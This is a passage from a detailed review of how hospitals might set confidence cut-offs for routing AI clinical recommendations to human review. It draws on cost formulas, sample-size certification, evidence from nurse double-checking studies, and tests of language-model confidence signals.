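| 10 times the cost of a review | 50% | 80% | 88.9% |
| 100 times | 95% | 98% | 98.9% |
| 1,000 times | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

No single cut-off suits this whole range. A hospital that used 80 percent for everything would leave many dangerous recommendations unchecked and spend time on harmless ones. At the highest stakes, the cut-off is so close to 100 percent that the score hardly matters, and checking every recommendation is simpler. Kang, Yang and Amin's co-signing rule for certain drugs works this way.

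The origin of the 80 percent cut-off is unclear. None of the protocols and papers discussed so far derives it for clinical use from the harm of an error and the cost of a check. The 0.8 in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* follows from a rejection cost used only as an illustration. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, 80 percent is a share of cases to accept, not a confidence level. Unless someone supplies such a derivation, hospitals should treat an 80 percent confidence cut-off as a convention.

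Other cut-offs in medicine also have unclear origins. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that many guidelines call a patient's five-year risk of another blood clot high above 30 percent, intermediate at 15 percent and low at 3 percent or less, and that it is unclear how these figures were calculated.

Developers sometimes choose a cut-off by trying several on validation data, which are cases set aside for tuning a system before its final test. Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* for software that sorts orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories. They tried six confidence cut-offs from 50 to 75 percent and chose 60 percent to balance accuracy against the number of cases deferred. They don't state how many times worse an uncaught error is than a review, but we can use the formula to work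 out the ratio their choice implies. For illustration, they assume that reviewers correct 70 percent of the errors sent to them. A cut-off of 60 percent then implies that an uncaught error is 1/(0.7 × 0.4), or about 3.6, times as bad as a review.

The software also deferred notes for weak evidence or language problems, but 15.6 percent of the answers it accepted were still wrong. On the 70 percent assumption, reviewing all the accepted notes too would have been worthwhile if an error were more than about nine times as bad as a review. The model was 87.9 percent accurate on the full test data but only 71.5 percent accurate on 5,000 notes that Ali and colleagues say they drew at random from that data, and this gap is far too large to be due to chance.

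A hospital may not know how bad an uncaught error is compared with a review, or may have too few staff to review every case the formula selects. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes methods that limit the share of rejected cases instead of relying on that comparison alone. A hospital with one pharmacist on at night might accept such a limit. It can still work backward through the formula to see how it is valuing errors. If the pharmacist can review only the cases that score below 80 percent, and catches half the errors in them, the hospital is acting as though an uncaught error were about 10 times as bad as a review.

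### Checking above the cut-off

In the formula so far, the review is the only check. With a dual signature, the first signer has already looked at the recommendation, so the second signer can catch only what she missed. If she catches a share k of the wrong recommendations, the share still wrong after her review is (1 − p)(1 − k). A second signature is worth its cost when

(1 − p)(1 − k)dH > C

where d is now the share of the remaining errors that the second signer catches.

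Confident recommendations need the second signature more than uncertain ones only if the first signer catches a much smaller share of errors as the confidence score rises. Suppose she catches 30 percent of errors at 90 percent confidence but 85 percent at 60 percent confidence. Of 100 recommendations scored at 90 percent, 10 are wrong and she misses 7. Of 100 scored at 60 percent, 40 are wrong and she misses 6, so the confident recommendations need the second signature slightly more.

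The figures are invented, and small changes reverse the result. The system makes four times as many errors at 60 percent confidence as at 90, so more errors remain at 90 only if the first signer is more than four times as likely to miss each one there. In the example she misses 70 percent of the errors at 90 and 15 percent at 60, a ratio of 4.7. If she caught half of the errors at 90, only 5 would remain, and the low-confidence recommendations would again need the second signature more.

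The argument is much weaker at the highest confidence levels. At 99 percent confidence, only 1 in 100 recommendations is wrong, so at most 1 error per 100 can remain even if the first signer approves everything without reading it. The table extends the example with more invented catch rates.

| Confidence score | Wrong per 1,000 before review | Share the first signer catches | Still wrong after the first signer |
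|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 85% | 60 |
| 80% | 200 | 55% | 90 |
| 90% | 100 | 30% | 70 |
| 95% | 50 | 20% | 40 |
| 99% | 10 | 10% | 9 |

Here the remaining errors peak at a score of 80. Suppose the hospital can require second signatures only where more than 50 in 1,000 recommendations are still wrong. It should then require them for scores of 60, 80 and 90, but not for 95 or 99. A rule requiring a second signature for every score above 80 would include the safest recommendations and leave out those at 60. Even when clinicians check less carefully as scores rise, a range of scores may work better than a single cut-off.

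The second signer also has to stay alert when the first does not. If the pharmacist sees the same 90 percent score and catches only 30 percent of the 7 remaining errors, he finds about 2. If he catches 85 percent of the 6 errors left when the score is 60 percent, he finds about 5. The case for double-checking confident advice therefore depends on hiding both the score and the first signer's answer from the second signer.

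An overconfident system would strengthen the case. If recommendations scored at 90 percent confidence are right only 75 percent of the time, 25 in 100 are wrong, and a first signer who catches 30 percent of those errors misses 17 or 18.

The choice between triggers hardly matters for the chemotherapy dose. At 88 percent confidence, 12 in 100 doses are wrong. If the oncologist catches a third of them, 8 remain, and a pharmacist who catches half of those finds 4. At five minutes a check, the pharmacist spends about two hours per error caught. At 99 percent confidence, with an oncologist who catches nothing, that would rise to about 17 hours. A hospital would surely spend that long to prevent a potentially fatal overdose, so the dose should get a second signature at either confidence level. The trigger matters more for recommendations with moderate stakes, where the hospital cannot check everything.

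### Testing a cut-off on local cases

These calculations treat p as known. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. But a hospital can run the system on its own past cases and count how many of the recommendations above the cut-off were right.

A raw count can be misleading in a small sample, because 20 correct answers out of 20 may be luck. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* instead uses the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of the true pass rate that allows for sample size. The cut-off passes only if the lower bound reaches the hospital's target. For a one-sided 95 percent bound, when all m accepted cases are correct, the formula simplifies to

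lower bound = m/(m + 2.706)

where 2.706 is the square of 1.645, the value from the normal distribution that corresponds to one-sided 95 percent confidence. With 52 correct cases, the bound is 52/54.706, or just over 95 percent. With 51 it falls just short. To certify 99 percent, a hospital needs 268 correct cases without a single error.

The Wilson bound is an approximation and is slightly lenient here. A system that is right exactly 95 percent of the time would still get 52 cases in a row right about 7 percent of the time. In an exact binomial calculation, the chance of such a run first falls below 5 percent at 59 cases (0.95^59 ≈ 0.0485).

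| Pass rate to certify | Error-free cases needed, Wilson bound | Error-free cases needed, exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 52 | 59 |
| 98% | 133 | 149 |
| 99% | 268 | 299 |
| 99.8% | 1,351 | 1,497 |

*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* notes that a single error among 60 accepted cases lowers the bound to 92.9 percent, so the test fails. With one error, a hospital would need 87 cases to certify 95 percent. A good system can also fail by chance. One that is right 98 percent of the time has only a 35 percent chance of getting 52 cases in a row right, so a hospital should collect many more than the minimum.

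These sample sizes limit what a hospital can certify. The liver surgeons and engineers who ran the study did not derive their 95 percent target from costs. When they raised it to 98 percent on two sets of acute cases, the protocol ruled out automatic acceptance in 85.5 percent of simulated trials on one set and 88.5 percent on the other. Each trial used 300 calibration cases, of which the software accepted about half, and with 150 accepted cases even one error fails a 98 percent target. They concluded that 95 percent was the highest target they could reliably certify with samples of that size. A target of 99.8 percent would require 1,351 accepted cases with no errors, and a hospital may need years to see that many for a single drug. This is another reason to check every high-stakes recommendation, whatever its score.

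Passing the test also reveals little about the cases closest to the cut-off. Suppose 90 of 100 accepted recommendations come from a group that is right 99 percent of the time, and the other 10, just above the cut-off, come from a group that is right only 60 percent of the time. The average is 95.1 percent, but a reviewer should see those 10 borderline cases. The cost formula applies to each case's own chance of being right, so a hospital should also check results just above the cut-off separately.

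The hospital should set the cut-off before it looks at the results. If it tries many cut-offs on the same cases and keeps the one that accepts the most, it may pick one that did well only by chance. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* reports that choosing the cut-off this way made the system miss its target substantially more often on new cases. Even two attempts on the same sample can double the chance of a false pass. By the study's calculation, a hospital would need 73 error-free cases instead of 52 to correct for that.

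### Why a cut-off may fail elsewhere

A cut-off that works in one hospital may fail in another because the same score can correspond to a different chance of disease. Suppose a system is well calibrated in a clinic where half of the patients have a disease, and it gives one patient an 80 percent chance of having it, or odds of 4 to 1. In a screening programme where only one person in ten has the disease, a person with the same test results has odds of 4 to 9, or a 31 percent chance. The same system would still display 80 percent unless someone recalibrated it.

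A system's accuracy also depends on its mix of typical and unusual cases. If a system is right on 99 percent of typical cases and 70 percent of unusual ones, it is right about 98 percent of the time in a hospital where 5 percent of cases are unusual. The same system is right only about 90 percent of the time in a specialist centre where 30 percent are unusual.

*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* shows this in its liver cancer cases. Without the radiologists' written conclusions, the share of accepted diagnoses that were right fell from 98.9 to 94.5 percent, and without any imaging reports it fell to 84.6 percent. A larger group with many more cases of cancer of the bile ducts inside the liver, a less common type, had a pass rate of 88.3 percent even with complete records. Running the model five times and taking the most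 common answer did not solve the problem, because the model often repeated the same mistake.

One possible remedy is to use different cut-offs for different answers. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and a separate cut-off for each class can do better. A hospital could then set higher cut-offs for the diagnoses that its system tends to get wrong. But it would need enough local cases to test each cut-off, and these are hardest to find for rare diseases.

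Even a perfectly calibrated score may need different cut-offs in different wards, because the harm from errors and the burden of review vary. Suppose a review catches half of all errors, and the harm from an uncaught error is 30 times the burden of a daytime review. The daytime cut-off is then 93.3 percent. If calling someone in at night triples the burden of a review, the cut-off falls to 80 percent. Neither figure would suit a ward where errors are more dangerous or reviewers less experienced.

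A hospital should repeat the test when it changes the model, the patients it serves or the data it feeds into the system. It also needs to keep looking for errors in the cases accepted above the cut-off, which may never be found if clinicians review only the cases below it. It can do this by sending reviewers a random sample of accepted cases without telling them the AI's answer. Repeating the 95 percent test would take a sample of at least 59 cases, and with only 59, the AI's answer would have to be right in all of them.

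## What a second check adds in hospital practice without AI

The cost formula requires an estimate of how many errors a second signer catches after the first has missed them. Hospitals have had two people check certain drugs for decades, and studies of those checks come closest to measuring this. The studies are evidence only about the second signature, because none of the checks involved an AI recommendation or a confidence score.

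### Two checkers who miss the same errors

Suppose each of two checkers misses 20 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. But people tend to miss the same things. If one checker misses a share a of errors, the other misses a share b, and their misses have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are independent), then

share that both miss = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

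If two checkers each miss 20 percent of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same error 12 percent of the time (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16). Of the 20 errors in 100 that the first checker misses, the second catches 8, compared with 16 if their misses were independent. The catch rate d in the cost formula falls from 80 to 40 percent, so an error has to be twice as harmful to justify the same signature.

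The first checker may also relax because a colleague will look next. If she misses 30 percent of errors, about 15 percent get past both checkers. If both relax that much, the pair is hardly better than one careful person working alone.

| Who checks | First misses | Second misses | Correlation | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One careful checker | 20% | – | – | 20% |
| Two, independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | 4% |
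| Two, correlated | 20% | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Two, correlated, first relaxes | 30% | 20% | 0.5 | 15.2% |
| Two, correlated, both relax | 30% | 30% | 0.5 | 19.5% |

Shared information, such as Pfeiffer's confusing label, is the most basic source of correlation between two checkers' errors. Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, distinguish errors caused by shared information from one person's own slips, which a colleague will probably not repeat.

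Seeing the first answer makes this worse. A check is "primed" when one checker tells the other what to expect, as when a nurse announces 5 units of insulin while holding up the syringe. Even without such a hint, the second checker usually knows whose work she is checking, and Koyama and colleagues suggest this alone may bias her. A junior nurse may also notice a senior colleague's error and not correct it, as researchers observed in one of the simulations Koyama and colleagues reviewed.

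The last source is reliance on the other checker, which psychologists call social loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* describes an experiment in which people watched an automated system for failures, alone or with a partner. Those with a partner cross-checked less and found 25 percent fewer failures, so the team as a whole did no better than one person alone. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, the loafing largely disappeared and teams did better than individuals.

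### The cost of two people who can say no

If either signer can block a recommendation, either can block a correct one. Suppose each wrongly refuses 5 percent of correct recommendations, independently. Both accept 90.25 percent (0.95 × 0.95), so requiring two signatures stops or delays 9.75 percent of correct recommendations, compared with 5 percent for one signature.

If 950 of 1,000 recommendations are correct and 50 are wrong, a single signer who misses 20 percent of errors lets 10 through and refuses about 48 correct recommendations. An independent second signer catches 8 of those 10 errors and refuses another 45 correct recommendations, or between five and six false vetoes for each extra error caught. If the two signers' misses and false vetoes both correlate at 0.5, the second signer catches only 4 more errors and adds about 23 false vetoes. The ratio is the same, but the second signer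 catches half as many errors.

The review by Koyama and colleagues gives no rates of false vetoes, so it cannot show whether 5 percent is realistic. The second check can also delay correct doses that nobody vetoes. *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, a commentary by Westbrook (2026), describes nurses looking for a colleague to do the second check while patients wait for pain relief or antibiotics. Westbrook leads medication safety research at Macquarie University in Sydney and campaigns to end mandatory double-checking.

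### What the medication trials found

Two reviews of medication double checks found little good evidence. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) drew on only three quantitative studies, according to the second review, by Koyama and colleagues. Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies published by October 2018. They rated three as good quality, and only two of those compared errors with and without a double check. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

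The largest trial dates from 1992 and covered 129,234 doses of oral, inhaled or topical drugs on three geriatric wards in Australia. Two wards switched between one nurse and two, while a third always used two. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, so it took about 1,160 double checks to prevent one recorded error. Even at a minute each, that is 19 hours of a second nurse's time. The researchers relied on voluntary incident reports for some kinds of error, and such reports miss many errors, so the real number prevented could have been higher.

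A trial of 5,238 insulin injections did not clearly show that double-checking reduces errors. The odds of an error were 28 percent lower with double-checking, but after the researchers accounted for the same nurses giving many of the injections, the estimated reduction shrank to 15 percent and was compatible with no effect. Nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the charts for errors in the other group. People under-report their errors, so this probably made double-checking look more effective than it was.

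Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, avoided that problem by planting errors in a simulation and watching what nurses did. Koyama and colleagues report that, among the 43 pairs of nurses, 33 percent noticed a wrong dose with a double check and 9 percent with a single check. For a wrong drug, the figures were 100 and 54 percent. The double-check group was giving insulin and the single-check group midazolam, a sedative, so some of the difference may be because nurses are warier of insulin. Two-thirds of the double-check group still missed the wrong dose, the kind of error that matters most in the chemotherapy example.

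The other good-quality comparison came from a Finnish hospital, where observers watched nurses give 1,058 doses. The odds of an error were 56 percent lower when nurses double-checked. Nobody assigned the checks at random, so the double-checked doses may have differed in other ways.

Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that double-checking reduces errors or harm. ISMP's reply, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, accepts that good studies are scarce but defends judicious use of independent checks. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because most of the reviewed studies did not record whether the checks were independent and so provide little evidence about the kind of check ISMP recommends.

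### Signing without checking

Across the studies that Koyama and colleagues reviewed, adherence to double-checking policies ranged from 52 to 97 percent. Overall adherence can be high even when staff often skip the most important step. In one children's hospital where observers watched 2,000 doses, nurses followed the policy at least 90 percent of the time for 11 of the 15 steps, but double-checked the dose calculation only 30 percent of the time. A pharmacist who skipped that step in the carboplatin example would not have found the old kidney result.

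Simulations show similar gaps. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check, and fewer than half checked the dosage. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, all 29 errors that a double check could still have stopped reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses checked the faulty step together and passed it as correct, so a more complete check would not have been enough.

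Staff may not agree on what the second signature means. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* compared policies at 16 English hospital trusts. Under one trust's policy, the second signer was meant to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings, but nurses there thought they were confirming only what was in the bag or syringe.

The most detailed evidence on independence comes from the observational study by Westbrook and her colleagues in a Sydney children's hospital. Trained observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' records with the patients' charts. The hospital's policy required independent double checks for 3,563 of the doses and set out the procedure step by step, with a flow chart.

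| What nurses did when the policy required an independent double check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

A hospital that counted only second signatures could have reported more than 90 percent compliance. For these drugs, there were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. The rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except wrong timing. After they adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and conditions, the odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. The study therefore found no evidence that primed checks reduce errors, though it could not rule out a moderate benefit.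 It included only 36 independent checks, too few to test their effect.

Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy did not require it. The odds of an error were 29 percent lower for the double-checked doses, and the raw rates were 29 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 37 without. Almost all of these checks were primed as well. Perhaps a check works better when a nurse in doubt asks for it, and less experienced nurses did ask more often. But nurses also asked more often when they were not multitasking, and they may make fewer errors then anyway, although the researchers tried to adjust for this.

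Each double check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If the double check accounted for the whole raw difference in the optional group, preventing one error took about 80 minutes of a second nurse's time. That time would be easier to justify for a serious error than for a trivial one. The same calculation isn't possible for drugs on the mandatory list, because the double-checked doses had no fewer errors.

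Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses adhered poorly because they were interrupted, had too much work, could not find a second nurse, or thought the drug was low-risk. These reasons have little to do with ignorance of the rules. Reminders, training with feedback, and barcode systems that track checks each improved adherence in some studies, but few researchers had evaluated them well.

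### When nurses really do check independently

Westbrook and her colleagues have since tested independent checks directly, in a randomised simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Each pair of nurses gave one set of drugs with single-checking and another with independent double-checking, and both sets contained planted errors. Single checks caught 66.3 percent of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7 percent.

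Single nurses missed 33.7 percent of errors, and pairs missed 22.3 percent. If the two nurses' misses were unrelated, pairs would have missed only about 11 percent. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.5 between their misses, assuming that each nurse missed as many errors in a pair as she did alone. Priming is an unlikely explanation because the nurses were not supposed to tell each other anything. Some errors are harder to see than others, and some nurses probably relaxed.

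Pairs of nurses caught more planted errors than nurses working alone. In her commentary, Westbrook stresses that nurses were 10 percent less likely to spot these errors when they worked in pairs, but that figure appears to compare the nurse who checked first with her own performance alone.

Double-checking raised error detection from 63.2 to 82.5 percent among nurses with at least five years' experience. Among less experienced nurses, detection went from 73.0 to 67.0 percent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Less experienced nurses thus detected more errors than experienced ones when checking alone, which counts against policies that treat a senior checker as always the safer choice. Independent checking took about five minutes longer per set of drugs, and most of the nurses said it would not be feasible on a busy ward.

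### Taking the second check away

Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024) studied what happened when a paediatric intensive care unit stopped requiring independent double checks, except for chemotherapy and intravenous feeding. Errors and harm did not differ before and after the change. Westbrook reports that the study followed 4,417 children over 40 months and that deaths in hospital did not increase either. This is evidence against requiring the check for everything, though a before-and-after study can miss a change in very rare errors. The study also doesn't establish whether the old checks were independent in practice. If nurses had mostly done primed checks, as in Sydney, the checks may have added little in the first place.

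Evidence on tiering the checks by drug is even weaker. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units. Those that double-checked only the preparation of high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked every drug. This is weak evidence against tiering, because units that did no double checks showed no clear difference from those that checked everything. If fewer checks caused more errors, the units with no double checks should have reported more errors too. The units also counted their own errors, and those that take high-alert drugs seriously may be better at reporting.

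Halligan (2025) describes a larger test under way in Britain, a five-year research programme on how hospitals could safely move to single-checking. The programme, funded by the National Institute for Health and Care Research, began in January 2025. It includes a planned trial in which groups of staff or wards switch at different times, and a planned study of cost-effectiveness. ISRCTN, a registry of clinical trials, lists a feasibility study in which observers will shadow nurses on wards that cut back routine double checks.

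### Chemotherapy has four checks

Even hospitals that want fewer double checks tend to keep them for chemotherapy. *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals* found that 94 of 97 hospitals required one before giving chemotherapy by injection or infusion. The joint standards of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) and the Oncology Nursing Society (ONS), *Antineoplastic Therapy Administration Safety Standards for Adult and Pediatric Oncology* (2024), go further and require four separate verifications for drugs given by injection or infusion.

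1. Before anyone prepares the drug, an approved member of staff verifies the order, including the dose calculation and the numbers that went into it.
2. During preparation, a second licensed clinician checks the vials, concentration and volume.
3. Before each administration, at least two licensed clinicians independently verify the prepared drug, including its name, dose, volume, rate and expiry date.
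4. At the patient's side, at least two licensed clinicians confirm the patient's identity, the drug, the dose and any pump settings.

Different checks catch different errors. If the order for 425 mg of carboplatin rests on an old kidney result, two clinicians can independently and correctly confirm that the bag contains 425 mg, while the patient still gets too much. The standard lists the dose calculation under the check before preparation, which does not require two people. ONS includes the calculation in its check before administration, so a hospital that followed its guidance would have another chance to notice the old result. The standards also require the record to state how often staff must re-evaluate laboratory data and what change should prompt a new calculation, which might protect this patient more than an extra signature would.

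One rule in the standards closely resembles tiered verification. When an order departs from a standard regimen, for example by raising the dose beyond the usual limit, hospital policy must require a supporting reference, authorisation by a second licensed practitioner, or both. The rule applies regardless of anyone's confidence. A reference alone can satisfy it, so a dual signature is not always required.

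It is unknown how much these steps reduce errors. The expert panel searched for studies, found few relevant ones, and based the standards largely on informal consensus and expert opinion. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* notes that ISMP ranks checklists and double checks only fourth of seven types of error-reduction strategy. Requiring four checks for a drug that can kill is a sensible precaution, but a hospital cannot use that requirement to set d in the cost formula.

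### Second review in pathology

Pathology is a better setting than injections for measuring what a second check catches. A laboratory can keep a biopsy slide and later give it to another pathologist without the original diagnosis, while an injection can't be repeated for a second person to check. Double reading of mammograms has the same advantage as pathology because the images also remain available.

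A disagreement between two pathologists does not show which one was right. The laboratory needs a further opinion, another test or the patient's later course to settle that. But a third pathologist who has seen both diagnoses is not judging independently.

The number of errors found also depends on which slides the laboratory selects. Suppose 20 of 1,000 slides are misdiagnosed, and 10 of those are among the 100 hardest. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors would find 8 by rereading the hard slides and 16 by rereading everything. Reviewing only the hard slides finds five times as many errors per slide, but it leaves 10 errors among slides that nobody rereads. These figures are invented, but the same trade-off applies to any protocol that concentrates second signatures on selected recommendations, so a high yield per review doesn't show that the hospital is catching most of its errors.

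### From bedside checks to AI recommendations

The clearest lesson for AI is that requiring independent checks does not make them independent. The Sydney hospital had a detailed policy, and nurses followed it for 1 percent of the doses. Two nurses checking the same syringe together will naturally talk about it. Software that hides the first signer's answer, as in the carboplatin example, could make checks more independent, but it could also make staff less willing to do them. In Sydney, the odds of a required double check were 28 percent lower when nurses used the electronic medication system instead of paper charts, possibly because both nurses had to log on.

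These catch rates do not transfer well to AI review. Bedside nurses mostly compare a drug with an order, whereas someone signing an AI recommendation has to decide whether the order is right. That can take more knowledge and time, and there may be no document to check against. The simulation with 82 nurses also had 640 chances to catch an error in 1,160 doses. A pharmacist reviewing a good AI system would see errors far less often, so the 77.7 percent catch rate could be too high an estimate.

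An AI draft may also raise the correlation between the signers' misses, because both can see the same wrong answer before they start. If the correlation rose to 0.8, two signers who each miss 20 percent of errors would both miss 16.8 percent. Out of 100 errors, the first signer would miss 20, and the second would catch only about 3 of those. Nobody can estimate the real correlation from medication checks, and experiments on group decisions made with AI advice are a more direct guide.

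A laboratory experiment with robots gives some reason for concern. According to the British Psychological Society (BPS), people who inspected products after a robot had done so looked for defects less attentively than people who worked alone, even though they believed they had taken responsibility for the task. The experiment lasted one session, and longer experience with the robot might have made participants more or less careful.

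Loafing may be the easiest of these problems to reduce, since in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* expecting individual feedback was enough to restore the advantage of working in pairs. A hospital could occasionally insert a recommendation it knows is wrong, block it from reaching a patient, and privately tell each signer what they missed.

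## Tests of confidence scores on stored cases

Researchers usually test a confidence score on stored cases of past patients whose diagnosis is known. They run the model on every case, accept the answers that score above a cut-off, and count how many of those are right. They then repeat this at other cut-offs. Plotting accuracy against the share of answers accepted automatically shows how much accuracy a hospital would gain by accepting fewer answers.

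Suppose a model is right on 84 of 100 cases. If its confidence score is useless, the answers the hospital accepts will be right about 84 percent of the time, however few it accepts. If the score is perfect, all 84 right answers rank above the 16 wrong ones, and the hospital can accept 84 percent of cases without an error. Real scores fall between these extremes.

No clinician acts on the answers in these tests, and no patient is affected. The results can show which recommendations would go to a reviewer, but not whether the reviewer would catch the errors or how carefully a first signer would read the rest.

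### Scoring the evidence instead of the answer

The most detailed recent test is in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, by Qiu, Sun and colleagues. It covers 1,605 cases in four groups. In three groups, a small language model questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and submitted a diagnosis. In the fourth, the liver cancer group, it read a finished record.

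When the model is ready to submit, the software has it rate the evidence collected, with the diagnosis and reasoning hidden so that a persuasive explanation cannot raise the score. The five possible answers range from "not sufficient at all" (worth 0) to "fully sufficient" (worth 1). The software reads the probability of each answer without having the model write anything, and corrects for answers the model gives high probability to even when the text is empty. The score is the average of the five values, weighted by these probabilities. If the model puts 60 percent on 1, 30 percent on 0.75 and 10 percent on 0.5, the score is 0.6 + 0.225 + 0.05 = 0.875.

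This score is useful only for ranking cases. It is not a confidence score in the strict sense, because a score of 0.875 doesn't mean that the diagnosis has an 87.5 percent chance of being right. A hospital therefore could not put it into the cost formula.

| Cases | Number | Right overall | Right in the top half by evidence score | Right in the top half by five-run agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
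| Seven acute conditions (MIRA-v2) | 551 | 84.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Acute abdominal pain (CDM) | 599 | 81.5% | 96.7% | 99.0% |
| Nine specialty groups (VivaBench) | 274 | 48.2% | 55.5% | 63.1% (225 cases only) |

The ranking worked very well on the seven acute conditions. Only 3 of the model's 88 wrong diagnoses were in the accepted half. A clinician reviewing the other half would have found errors in about a third of the cases.

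A wrong diagnosis can get a high evidence score, as happened in one of the abdominal pain cases. The patient had an inflamed gallbladder, but the ultrasound lacked some of the usual signs. In the first run, the model diagnosed biliary colic, which is pain from gallstones without inflammation. It got the diagnosis right in four further runs. The first run's evidence score was 0.853, high enough for automatic acceptance, because the model had collected enough evidence, even though it misread it.

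On the cases from many specialties, accuracy in the accepted half fell well short of the 95 percent target. The most accurate of the three models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reached 86.1 percent. Qiu and colleagues mainly blame the models' weak diagnoses. But the small model diagnosed 132 of the 274 cases correctly, so a score that ranked every correct diagnosis above every wrong one would have put all 132 in the accepted half and reached 96 percent. The evidence score reached 55.5 percent, not much better than the 48.2 percent expected from picking cases at random.

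The design has three tiers, and the hospital chooses one for a whole service, not for each patient. The hospital first tests the single-run tier on its own past cases. If the Wilson bound for the accepted cases is below 95 percent, the hospital tests the second tier. In this tier, the model works through each case five times, and the score measures how closely the five diagnoses agree. If the second tier also fails, clinicians review every case.

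Qiu and colleagues simulated this procedure 200 times for each group, drawing different calibration cases each time. The acute conditions passed with a single run in 98 percent of simulations. The abdominal pain cases passed with a single run in only 17.5 percent and usually needed five runs. In 3.5 percent of their simulations, the procedure approved a setting that then missed the target on new cases. The VivaBench cases never passed, even with the target lowered to 90 percent. Complete liver records ended in full review in 72 percent of simulations.

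These results depend heavily on one small model, which played the patient and the doctor, rated the evidence, and judged whether each diagnosis was right. A larger model's judgments matched the small model's on 99.5 percent of the acute cases, but on only 86 to 90 percent of the VivaBench cases.

### Asking a model how sure it is

A simpler signal is a number that the model writes itself. Qiu and colleagues asked the model the same question about the evidence, with the answer as a probability between 0 and 1. More than 60 percent of the replies were either 1.0 or 0.95. If a hospital wants to accept half of its cases, the cut-off falls inside a large group of ties, so which of the tied cases get reviewed is random. Depending on how the ties were broken, the largest share of cases that the hospital could accept at 98 percent accuracy ranged from 39.6 to 60.4 percent. A cut-off of 80 percent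 would avoid these ties by accepting all the tied cases.

The evidence score gave each of the 551 acute cases a different value, which may be its main advantage. Qiu and colleagues also made 30 pairwise comparisons between signals, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Boie and colleagues measured stated confidence in the answer itself, using 100 exam questions from each of 20 specialties. They grouped the answers by confidence, compared average confidence with accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. The average gap was 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.7 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 ranked second of the six models on accuracy but fifth on calibration, so a hospital can't assume that an accurate model also has well-calibrated confidence scores.

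The gap also varied by specialty, from 4.1 points for questions about skin to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. The same cut-off could therefore let through very different numbers of errors in different departments. A gap of 10 points does not mean that at least one recommendation in ten is confidently wrong, although Boie and colleagues equate the two. A model that gives its answers a confidence score of 60 percent and is right 70 percent of the time has the same gap, but it is too cautious.

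Developers can also use token probability, the probability that a model assigned to the text of its answer while generating it. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) compared it with stated confidence on 2,487 US exam questions in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a model that is 90 percent sure of a wrong answer scores 0.81 on that question. Token probability had the better Brier score for every model, though for GPT-4o it scored only slightly better, at 0.09 compared with 0.10 for stated confidence.

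In Qiu and colleagues' acute cases, however, token probability did much worse than the evidence score, with 89.8 percent right in the top half. This is probably because the probability of a written diagnosis depends partly on how common its wording is, whereas a multiple-choice answer is a single letter whose probability reflects the choice between options.

Training can improve stated confidence. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, retrained two models that answer questions about medical images. They had each model answer every question 10 times and used the share it got right as the target for its confidence. They also repeated the questions with the image blacked out, so that each model would learn to lower its confidence when losing the image made it less accurate.

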